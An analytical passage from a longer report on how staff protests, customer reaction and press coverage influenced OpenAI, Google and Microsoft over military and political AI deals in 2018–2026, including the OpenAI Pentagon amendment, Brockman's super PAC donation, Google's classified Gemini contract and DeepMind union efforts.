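OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach. The company runs the models itself and says its automated filters will let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. But a list of names and locations may not be enough for a filter to identify who those people are or how the Pentagon got the data. OpenAI also counts its security-cleared engineers as a safeguard, and they might well notice misuse. But according to the amendment of 27 February, their job includes helping government employees use the system, possibly in combat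 commands, so they would be monitoring the same customers they were there to help.

OpenAI would then have to be willing to walk away. But it had just seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing terms, which gave it a reason to settle any dispute quietly.

### A partial reversal or a clarification?

OpenAI and the Pentagon both presented the new language as a clarification. Altman said the additions would make the company's principles "very clear", and a Pentagon official told Axios they showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". On this account, OpenAI had always meant to forbid such surveillance but had expressed this badly. Some support for this comes from OpenAI's blog post of 28 February, which already listed mass domestic surveillance as a red line.

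Whatever OpenAI intended, the published wording of 28 February plausibly allowed the Pentagon to use its system to study Americans' movements with bought data, while the wording of 2 March barred it from doing so deliberately. The original contract also had a paragraph of rules for "intelligence activities", which would be odd if OpenAI had always meant to exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

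If it was signed, the amendment is best described as a partial reversal. OpenAI gave the Pentagon less than it had originally agreed to, but kept the deal, the permission for all lawful purposes and the clause on autonomous weapons. Google's staff got more in 2018, when the company declined to renew its Maven contract.

### Who moved OpenAI on the contract?

The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to pressure. OpenAI signed on a Friday, people objected over the weekend, and the company announced new terms on Monday. According to Axios, Altman approached Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, to rework the contract, so the Pentagon did not impose the change.

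Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to be especially clear about Americans' civil liberties, including in the use of bought data, because "there was so much focus on this". This is good evidence that the reaction caused the amendment, since an executive who wanted to take the credit would more naturally have said that the company had found the problem itself. However, the remark doesn't show whose attention influenced OpenAI.

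OpenAI might have corrected the contract without public pressure, but the timing suggests that the pressure mattered. Altman conceded that the deal was "definitely rushed", and contracts written in a hurry often need correcting. OpenAI also seems to have been able to resist the Pentagon without public pressure, if it did reject the clause on refusal rates during the negotiations. But on 28 February, the company said it was "confident" that the contract already ruled out mass surveillance. Two days later, it changed the part that critics had attacked. An ordinary legal review might have found the same gap eventually, but finding it that weekend would have been a coincidence.

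The Pentagon had its own reasons to accept the change. It had to reassure the public that it did not intend to spy on Americans, and accepting gave it a chance to portray Anthropic as unreasonable. The official told Axios that the Pentagon was always ready for "reasonable discussion", as it had been with OpenAI, and that Anthropic was not. This helps explain why OpenAI got its amendment so quickly, but not why it asked for one.

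Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees about bought data before its public quarrel with the Pentagon, and one of the main reasons their talks failed was that it insisted on firmer limits on surveillance. OpenAI then obtained language on the same subject within three days of a public outcry, which suggests that the outcry weakened the Pentagon's resistance as well as OpenAI's. The two cases are hard to compare, however, because Anthropic also wanted a firm ban on autonomous weapons, its relations with the Pentagon had soured, and the language OpenAI accepted may be weaker than what Anthropic wanted.

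Press exposure played a smaller part than in 2024. OpenAI announced the deal and published the disputed clauses itself, so most of the coverage was criticism rather than exposure. Reporting, especially an article in *The Atlantic* about what Anthropic had sought, did help critics see why the omission of bought data mattered, but they could have found the omission by reading OpenAI's blog post.

It is harder to tell whether staff or customers had more influence. The Decoder credits both, saying the employees' doubts and the cancelled accounts were "enough to get OpenAI's attention". Altman addressed his explanation to staff first, and OpenAI depended on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, which suggests that staff mattered more. But he also tried to answer thousands of questions on X, and his regret that the deal "looked opportunistic" was about the company's image, which suggests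 concern about customers and the wider public. OpenAI also did not give employees the independent legal review that some of them wanted, at least not publicly.

The public reaction, including the loss of customers, was probably at least as important as the staff's. Employees can put up with a contract they dislike while arguing about it internally for months, as Google's did over Maven, but customers uninstalling an app give managers a reason to act before the end of the weekend. Still, it is quite possible that either group's protest alone would have produced the same two sentences. OpenAI lost little by adding them, since the Pentagon was willing to accept them and the company kept the contract.

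### Brockman's $50 million

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It formed in 2025 to help elect candidates friendly to the AI industry in the 2026 midterms. It has spent tens of millions of dollars and campaigned against candidates who want stricter rules on AI or limits on new data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The super PAC said the Brockmans had promised it $50 million in total, and they paid half. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is another backer.

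The money was the couple's own. OpenAI's policy was not to fund super PACs, as its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, explained to staff in a memo earlier in the year. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Lehane told CNN the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. In the same week, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to a group campaigning for more AI regulation.

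The argument continued even though the money was Brockman's and not the company's. He was OpenAI's president and co-founder, so voters and politicians could easily take his donation as a sign of what OpenAI wanted. At a meeting in May, employees questioned Lehane about the company's relationship with Leading the Future. Rather than ask Brockman to stop, some also tried to offset part of his donation's effect by giving their own money to the opposing side, which supports candidates who favour stronger rules. Google's staff did not use this form of protest over Maven or Dragonfly.

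On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had any visibility into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI," it added. The statement also supported strong safety standards and criticised "astroturfing", the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one, but it did not accuse Leading the Future of this.

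Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees the statement before it came out. The discussion that followed is the best evidence of what changed Brockman's mind. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, describes internal messages from 1 to 11 June. They include a warning that researchers would leave for Anthropic, Kwon's replies to the complaints, and a statement from Brockman that he planned to give no more.

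The public learned of this almost four months later, when *The New York Times* reported on 30 September that Brockman was withdrawing his support. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes what he told staff, quoting the phrase "so much of a distraction".

Strictly speaking, the reversal came from Brockman, one of OpenAI's most powerful executives, and not from the company, which had never made the donation. It covered only the half he had not yet paid, and there is no report that the super PAC returned the first $25 million. The phrase "no plans" also commits him to very little. Google's executives used the same words about a Chinese search engine in December 2018, long before they were willing to say that they had ended the project.

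### Why he stopped halfway

The timing suggests that staff pressure influenced Brockman more than the press did. He had publicly backed Leading the Future for most of a year, and within days of employees' complaints he told them he would give no more. The report in *The New York Times* cannot have influenced that decision, which he had already announced internally in June. Earlier coverage of the super PAC may have, since it was one way employees learned what the group was doing. But the donation was not secret, so press exposure explains little here.

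The warning about Anthropic was serious, though it came from inside a dispute and may have been exaggerated. Hirschman's exit and voice worked together here, because employees were complaining while pointing to a specific company they could join. Anthropic had stood up to the Pentagon in February and was funding the opposite side of the political argument. A researcher who disliked Brockman's donation could therefore move to a direct competitor whose politics were closer to their own. Nobody has shown that anyone left for this reason, but managers had to decide how to respond before they could know whether anyone would.

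Brockman's reported use of the word "distraction" is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Employees were raising the donation, which would make it a distraction. But he was speaking to the people who had complained, so he had a reason to sound responsive. Calling the donation a distraction would also let him give way without conceding that the critics were right.

One source has said that Brockman also had his own concerns about the super PAC, Leading the Future. This may well be true, since the group had become unpopular. But a source friendly to Brockman would have an interest in presenting the retreat as his own choice, and he is not known to have voiced such concerns before employees pressed the company. Both explanations could also be true, as the employees' complaints may have led him to act on doubts he already had.

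OpenAI's commercial and political interests are a stronger rival explanation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, called for mandatory national safety requirements for AI and for more state legislation in the meantime. Asking for those laws would have been awkward while the company's president paid for campaigns against politicians who wanted stricter regulation. The article came three months after the June messages, but OpenAI was already moving in the same direction when it published its statement on 1 June. Other executives may have wanted Brockman to stop for the sake of the company's credibility in Congress. Even then, the staff would deserve some credit, because their questions in May had made the conflict hard to ignore.

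Andreessen Horowitz, another prominent backer of Leading the Future, faced criticism for its support but was still supporting the group when Brockman's retreat became public. If public criticism alone were enough to drive donors away, we might have expected the firm to retreat too. Unlike OpenAI, it does not depend on hundreds of AI researchers who could easily leave for a competitor. The comparison supports the case that staff pressure mattered but doesn't settle it, because the firm may have believed in the cause more strongly.

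Employees were probably the main cause of Brockman's decision, though the evidence depends heavily on one outlet's account of the messages. Their complaints were recent and specific, and came with a threat that only employees could make. Customers are a less likely cause. They had rushed to leave ChatGPT three months earlier, over the Pentagon contract, and there is no sign of a similar rush in June.

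Their success required little of OpenAI. The company lost no revenue when Brockman kept his own money, and it no longer had to explain why its president was funding a campaign that many of its researchers opposed. Winning that argument did not make it safe for staff to criticise the company. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI denies.

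## Why did Google staff fail to stop a Pentagon deal in 2026?

Eight weeks after OpenAI announced new limits on its Pentagon contract, Google signed a contract that let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful" government purpose. Employees protested much as they had against Project Maven in 2018, with an open letter to Sundar Pichai and several public resignations. This is the closest case to a repeat of Maven, since the company and the customer were the same, but this time Google kept the contract.

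### The end of the weapons pledge

The 2018 protesters had won the end of Maven and a written promise that Google would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google withdrew that promise before the new dispute began, by deleting that section of its AI Principles on 4 February 2025. It cited global competition in AI and the need for companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google still promised human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights.

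Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later told staff that the principles had not changed. He seems to have meant that Google still reviews each project and goes ahead only if the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. In 2018 Google had used that test only for technology likely to cause overall harm, and had ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until 2026, objects in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Competition may be a good reason for Google to do more military work, but it doesn't explain why the company had to give up its fixed limits.

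The change was especially sensitive at DeepMind. Its founders sold the lab to Google in 2014 on the promise that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. In 2018, Hassabis and other senior staff signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. A union campaign at DeepMind began when Google dropped its own pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED.

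Google was also becoming better able to sell to the military. Its cloud division had lacked certifications it needed for the JEDI cloud contract, but in May 2025 it said it had Pentagon authorisation for Impact Level 6, the level for secret data, and that customers could run Gemini at that level. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" terms.

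### Turner's attempt to win over one executive

After officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot dead at least two people in January 2026, Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department and campaigned to end the sales. He soon widened the campaign to military contracts, because by late February the press was reporting that Google was close to accepting the Pentagon's terms.

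He thought another petition would be useless, since Google had already ignored a large one about immigration enforcement. He also doubted that Google would care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned. AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he looked for ten of them, then decided that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and publicly criticised the immigration authorities.

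About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division signed a private petition to Dean within a day or two. Turner encouraged Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, and he did so on 9 March. This was bold for a Google executive, because the company had taken no public position.

Turner also spent part of his holiday writing a 25-page proposal, so that Dean would have something specific to ask Pichai for. It included contract language against autonomous targeting without human control and against mass profiling, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud division, would advise on contracts and could delay each one by up to ten days. Pichai could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose it if he did.

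Turner presented this to Dean over lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred him to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Google signed the contract before he got an answer.

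Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google would never accept terms allowing all lawful uses. He circulated a memo arguing that it would, citing the company's large government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of giving way when less was at stake. He had no access to the negotiations, but his forecast was right, which lends some weight to his view of the company's motives.

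Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and infers from the weak final terms that Dean never made the threat. That is plausible, but Dean may have argued hard and lost, or judged that Pichai would let him leave. Turner will not discuss the details of their lunch, and he is openly disappointed in most of the people he approached. The theory that one irreplaceable person could change the company's decision therefore remains untested.

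The campaign may have affected the Pentagon more than Google. *The New York Times* reported on 18 March, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. The signatures on the court brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind, so he can plausibly claim to have helped slow the deal. But Google could have responded to the officials' doubts by offering more generous terms. Its terms were very generous, though there is no direct evidence that this was the reason.

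### The open letter and the contract

On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees publicly asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed the Pentagon deal hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The letter could hardly have changed a deal that managers had been negotiating for at least two months. Turner signed the letter, although he disagreed with a ban on all classified contracts.

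The contract names two things that Google's AI "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons without proper human control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had called OpenAI's amendment a significant improvement, said that Google's contract lacked even the guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have obtained. He also read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its protections.

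Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. Unlike Sam Altman in March, it did not apologise. An anonymous DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the company had never clearly told employees it was negotiating the contract or had signed it, and that some had not heard of the protest letter either. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by 4 May.

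### Resignations and a concession

Turner left without another job to go to because he could no longer bring himself to work after Google signed. In June René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, resigned over the military contracts. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that he called the decision "unavoidable". When Turner published his essay in July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

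Dean left Google in August, although Pichai tried to keep him. Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connected the departure to the Pentagon. In the same week, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind and became its chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributes the laboratory's troubles to different causes. There is not enough evidence to count Dean's departure as a protest.

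Two more researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for classified and military uses. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had stopped working the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to, but gave no total.

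Liguori won a concession, but not on the issue she had resigned over. She published her employment terms, which included a lifelong nondisparagement agreement. In early November a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who criticised Google after leaving, according to Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026). Google also said it would ease the terms for new employees, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports.

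Current staff challenged the clause too, and Google backed down within weeks, much as OpenAI had over its exit papers in 2024. Publicity was probably the main cause, although British whistleblowing law already limited what Google could enforce and a union was trying to recruit its staff. The concession shows that Google's managers did not refuse on principle to respond to protest in 2026. They dropped a clause that brought in no revenue but conceded nothing on the contract.

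### The union campaign at DeepMind

On 5 May two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked Google to recognise them at DeepMind. Members wanted to stop the US military and Israel from using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). The request covered about 1,000 people connected with the London office. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise.

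Two weeks later, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks achieved little. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said managers had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

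On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes over union recognition. If the committee finds enough support among staff, it can trigger a ballot whose result Google would have to respect. No ballot had taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of staff who would be represented at 1,200.

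The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on systems that automate killing. Google says the law would let them negotiate over things like holiday pay and hours, but not over which customers the company serves. Google is probably right that it wouldn't have to negotiate over customers, because Britain's compulsory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. A recognised union could still make protest easier to organise and harder to ignore. Liguori said that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies could not withstand a strike, but she did not think one was close.

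Parliament has given unions a right of access to workplaces, which petitions had not won. After that, in November, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that these include the large site at King's Cross in London.

### Google's case for the deal

Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said in April that the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of technology firms supporting national security. She added that Google still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its own policies and gives employees ways to raise concerns.

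Hassabis thinks that AI companies need to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail, and that taking part in decisions is worth more than formal rules. He once tried to put DeepMind under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. He later argued that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis.

The argument about democracies is serious, because someone who expects authoritarian states to adopt military AI could reasonably conclude that the best American laboratories should help the Pentagon. This supports having a contract, but it doesn't justify leaving out enforceable limits. Turner's proposal would have allowed Google to supply a good deal of military AI while refusing particular uses.

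Google also needs to know what a customer is building to weigh benefits against harms case by case, and it may not get that information under this contract. Turner accepts that case-by-case review sometimes works, because Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Under the classified deal, however, the Pentagon need not tell Google how it uses Gemini. Managers reassured staff that the military would only get access through a programming interface, which normally lets a provider see what customers ask for. But Turner guesses that the software will run on isolated military servers that send nothing back to Google.

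### 2018 and 2026 side by side

The two disputes differed in almost every way that might have affected the outcome. The percentages for 2026 are based on an assumed Alphabet workforce of about 190,000, more than twice its size in 2018.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures as a share of staff | About 4,000, or 4.7% | About 600 at first, or 0.3%; about 1,000 a week later, or 0.5% |
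| Resignations | About a dozen by mid-May | Four named people by October; others reported without a total |
| Secrecy | Most staff learned of the contract five months after signing | The press reported the talks beforehand, but Google did not announce the deal to staff |
| Contract value | About $15 million to Google over 18 months, with hopes of much more | No published figure; an earlier prototype contract was worth up to $200 million |
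| Rivals' conduct | Amazon and Microsoft were willing to take over the work | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms |
| Government attitude | The Pentagon wanted Google's help but did not punish refusal | The government had tried to shut Anthropic out of federal work |
| Labour market | AI specialists scarce and technology firms hiring | Leading researchers scarce, but layoffs common elsewhere |
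| Internal channels | Busy mailing lists and a company social network | Many lists and the social network closed |

The signature counts are not quite comparable, because the 2018 petition circulated for about two months, while the last published count in 2026 came after one week. Still, the 2018 petition had more than 3,100 signatures within a month of the first press reports, at a much smaller company. Matching the 2018 share of staff today would take roughly 9,000 signatures.

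### Testing the explanations

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting for weakening tech workers. She told Beatrice Nolan of *Fortune* that companies want to move money into AI and think it may replace engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher also thought that automation had made resistance harder. This is a good explanation for why fewer people across the company signed, since engineers who fear layoffs have reason to keep quiet.

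Layoffs are a much weaker explanation for the people who build Gemini. DeepMind had made no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and its managers worried about losing staff. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his company's team, and that OpenAI then hired him away. Researchers like these had at least as much bargaining power as the engineers who opposed Maven, but few of them used it publicly against the contract.

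A second explanation for the small petition is that Google limited internal communication. According to Laura Nolan, the company learned from Maven that open discussion helped protesters, and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. She had resigned over Maven, so she may have learned some of this from former colleagues, but other accounts are consistent with hers. Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising through large channels. He posted his criticisms in a DeepMind discussion group, noted who reacted with a heart, and approached those people privately. Liguori said that moderators deleted links she posted about Google's work for Israel if they contained the word "genocide".

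Turner's experience also shows that the limits did not prevent organising. One of his posts received more than 125 hearts, and his private petition gathered 250 signatures almost overnight. Reaching the rest of Google may have been much harder, because people there didn't share a discussion group with the protesters. A better network would have produced more signatures, but nobody knows whether Pichai would have given way to 9,000 in 2026. He had given way to far fewer in 2018.

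The willingness of rivals to supply the military is a fairly weak explanation, because Amazon and Microsoft were ready to replace Google on Maven in 2018 and Google still gave up that contract. In 2026 Google could say that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, so refusing would have deprived the military of little. But rivals probably made more difference to the publicity. Google was the company that had secretly gone into drone warfare in 2018, but in 2026 it was following OpenAI, which had already drawn most of the public's anger. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google hoped people had "moved on".

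The government's treatment of Anthropic gave Google an obvious reason to sign. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) took the dispute as a sign of how far the administration would go to make technology companies "fall in line". In some ways Google had more to lose than Anthropic, because it also faced antitrust cases. No Google executive is known to have said that fear of punishment was the main reason Google signed, but an executive who felt threatened would have had little reason to say so.

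Some evidence suggests that fear was not the whole explanation. A federal court had suspended the measures against Anthropic a month before Google signed. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic and still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, so companies could at least object in public. Google filed no brief, despite several memos from Turner urging its lawyers to file one. Above all, fear doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI. The Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's language on surveillance in March, and Google could have asked for the same wording without much risk.

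A change in Google's view of defence work best fits the order of events. Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. In the months after dropping the pledge, it obtained its authorisation for secret data and its prototype contract, so military work was already part of its plans by 2026. Diane Greene had also wanted such work in 2018, but other executives worried that it would damage Google's image. The word "proudly" in the 2026 memo suggests that this worry had faded, or at least that Google no longer wanted to show it.

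This explains why Google wanted a contract, but not why it agreed to such loose terms. If the managers who assured Turner that Google would refuse "all lawful use" were sincere, they still expected limits in March. The Pentagon's pressure and the example of Google's rivals better explain why the limits disappeared.

Google also faced different choices in 2018 and 2026. In 2018 its staff demanded that it cancel Maven, but it let a small contract run out instead. In 2026 employees asked it to reject a contract it was about to sign, and then to abandon one it had just signed. Declining to renew a contract is easier than either, because the company breaks no agreement and can wait for the anger to subside before the work stops. The comparison will be fairer when the new contract comes up for renewal.

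### What two cases cannot separate

We can't tell how much each difference mattered, because we have only two cases and they differ in at least half a dozen ways. We would expect both layoffs and closed mailing lists to make a petition smaller, and Google had both by 2026. To separate their effects, we would need a company that had cut jobs but left its internal forums open, or one that had closed its forums without cutting jobs.

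The conduct of rivals and the punishment of Anthropic are also hard to separate, since both followed from the Pentagon's demand for the same terms from every company. Google's changed view of defence work is similarly hard to separate from politics. The company withdrew its weapons pledge two weeks after a new administration took office. This may be a coincidence, or managers may already have been adjusting to what they expected the government to want.

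OpenAI offers a limited comparison. That same spring it faced the same Pentagon, many of the same rivals and much the same labour market, yet its staff and customers obtained an amendment. The clearest difference is that people deleted ChatGPT in large numbers, while no similar reaction from Google's customers has been reported. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, was disappointed that Google's contract had attracted less debate than OpenAI's, both publicly and inside the company. This suggests that publicity and customer pressure explain some of the difference in contract terms. But unlike Google, OpenAI also looked hypocritical, because Altman had just backed Anthropic's limits.

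The Maven protesters' victory probably made the 2026 protest harder to win, and would have done so even if the labour market, the government and the other AI companies had stayed the same. Google closed channels that the Maven protesters had used, and Pentagon officials still remembered the lost contract when they negotiated in 2026.

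## How have other AI companies and projects responded to protest and exposure?

The disputes over Maven, Dragonfly and the Pentagon's 2026 contracts each involved several pressures, so it is hard to say which mattered most. In some other cases, one pressure clearly dominated. The main pressure on Google over the ethics council it set up in 2019 was a staff petition, and the main pressure on Meta over its chatbot rules was a reporter's questions. Both companies gave way quickly. But Google and Microsoft kept other large government contracts despite open protest from their employees.

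### Google's ethics council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to advise Google on hard questions under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

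On 1 April, the employee group Googlers Against Transphobia (2019) published a letter calling for James's removal. It gathered signatures from 2,476 of their colleagues, about 2.5% of Alphabet's staff. According to CNN (2019), the group cited tweets in which James attacked the Equality Act, a bill to outlaw discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Common Dreams (2019) reported that more than 300 outside experts and advocates also signed the letter.

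Google closed the whole council (ATEAC) on 4 April, three days after the petition appeared and nine days after announcing the members. In its statement, Google explained only that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and did not mention the petition or James.

The council had other problems. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, had resigned on 30 March, before the petition came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Some employees also objected to Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company, whose appointment revived the argument over military AI (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). But the council had never met, and Google could have replaced one or two members. The petition turned a problem with the membership into a public fight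 and is very likely the main reason Google cancelled the council so quickly.

The staff had asked Google only to remove James. Google may have found it easier to dissolve the whole council, since expelling her alone would have angered conservatives in Washington who already accused the company of political bias. Closing the council cost Google no revenue and broke no contract. It also left Google without the outside advice on its AI Principles that the council was meant to give, so the petitioners' victory did not clearly improve oversight.

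### Microsoft: what the newspaper did and what the protesters did

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to Unit 8200, an intelligence unit of the Israeli military. *The Guardian* presented the decision as a direct result of its reporting. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft workers named after the company's cloud platform, saw it as a victory for protest. Hossam Nasr, a group organiser, called it "validation that direct action works, that escalation works" (KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026)).

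The protesters' campaign against Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military began long before the newspaper's reporting and was under way by October 2024. In May 2025 the group sent every Microsoft executive a petition signed by more than 2,000 employees, a little under 1% of the workforce, and got no reply, according to a dismissed employee quoted by GeekWire.

Microsoft did respond to the wider complaint that month. In a statement, it said it had heard concerns from employees and the public about media reports on the Israeli military's use of its technology, and had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm "in response" (Microsoft (2025)). Employees can therefore claim some credit for this first review, although journalists also helped prompt it. The review found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry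 had broken the terms of service. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported that Microsoft also acknowledged in the statement that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza.

*The Guardian* published its investigation on 6 August with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls from the mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review because the article had raised "additional and precise allegations", and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The cut-off came 50 days after the article.

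The best-known protests all took place between the announcement of the second review and the cut-off. Less than a week after the announcement, dozens of people occupied part of Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington (Buncombe, 2025, *Microsoft workers occupy HQ in protest against company's ties to Israeli military*). Police arrested 20 of them on 20 August. Other protesters paddled kayaks up to executives' waterfront homes, and on 26 August seven people occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. None of these protests can have caused the second review, though they could have influenced what Microsoft did with the findings.

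At a press conference a few hours after police cleared his office, Smith said such protests were "not necessary in order to get us to pay attention" and distracted from the company's conversations with other employee groups, according to GeekWire. He also said *The Guardian* "did a fair job in its reporting", though he thought some of its information was false and much of the rest still needed testing.

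A month later, Smith told staff about the cut-off in an email, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He went further this time, thanking the newspaper and explaining that it had drawn on "sources outside Microsoft that had information we could not access". Microsoft does not look at its customers' stored data in such investigations, so it could not check the unit's files itself. Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, but he did not mention the protests.

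His silence about the protesters is weak evidence. An executive who had just dismissed people for occupying his office would be unlikely to credit them even if they had changed his mind. His thanks to *The Guardian* are more informative, because companies rarely thank a newspaper for exposing them, and he gave a specific reason that fits the sequence of events. Still, it suited him to credit a newspaper rather than a group demanding an end to all of Microsoft's Israeli contracts.

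Microsoft's second review found evidence that the first had missed. Smith wrote that it came from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. It concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft presumably had many of these records in May, when it reported that it had found nothing. The lawyers most likely learned from the article where to look. Or Microsoft may not have looked very hard the first time, in which case the publicity mattered as much as the information.

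*The Guardian* almost certainly caused the second review and very likely caused the cut-off. The protesters probably helped cause the first review, and by August they had made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter. There is no good evidence that the occupations changed the outcome. But we can't say what *The Guardian* would have achieved at a company whose staff were indifferent. Smith wrote that the newspaper's reports relied on outside sources only "in part", so some of its information may have come from Microsoft employees.

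Microsoft only partly reversed course, conceding much less than the protesters wanted. They had demanded that it end all contracts with Israel immediately and pay reparations to Palestinians. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, but Smith told staff that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft's final report on the affair, confirmed that the company still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including language translation.

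Microsoft's cut-off may have had little practical effect on Unit 8200. The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming military operations. He had an obvious reason to play down any harm, but if the unit had already moved the recordings, Microsoft no longer held them by the time of the cut-off.

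The final report also said that Microsoft was revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and that it had opened a channel for employees to report suspected misuse of its technology, anonymously if they like. The new channel addresses, at least formally, the protesters' complaint that "proper channels" did not work.

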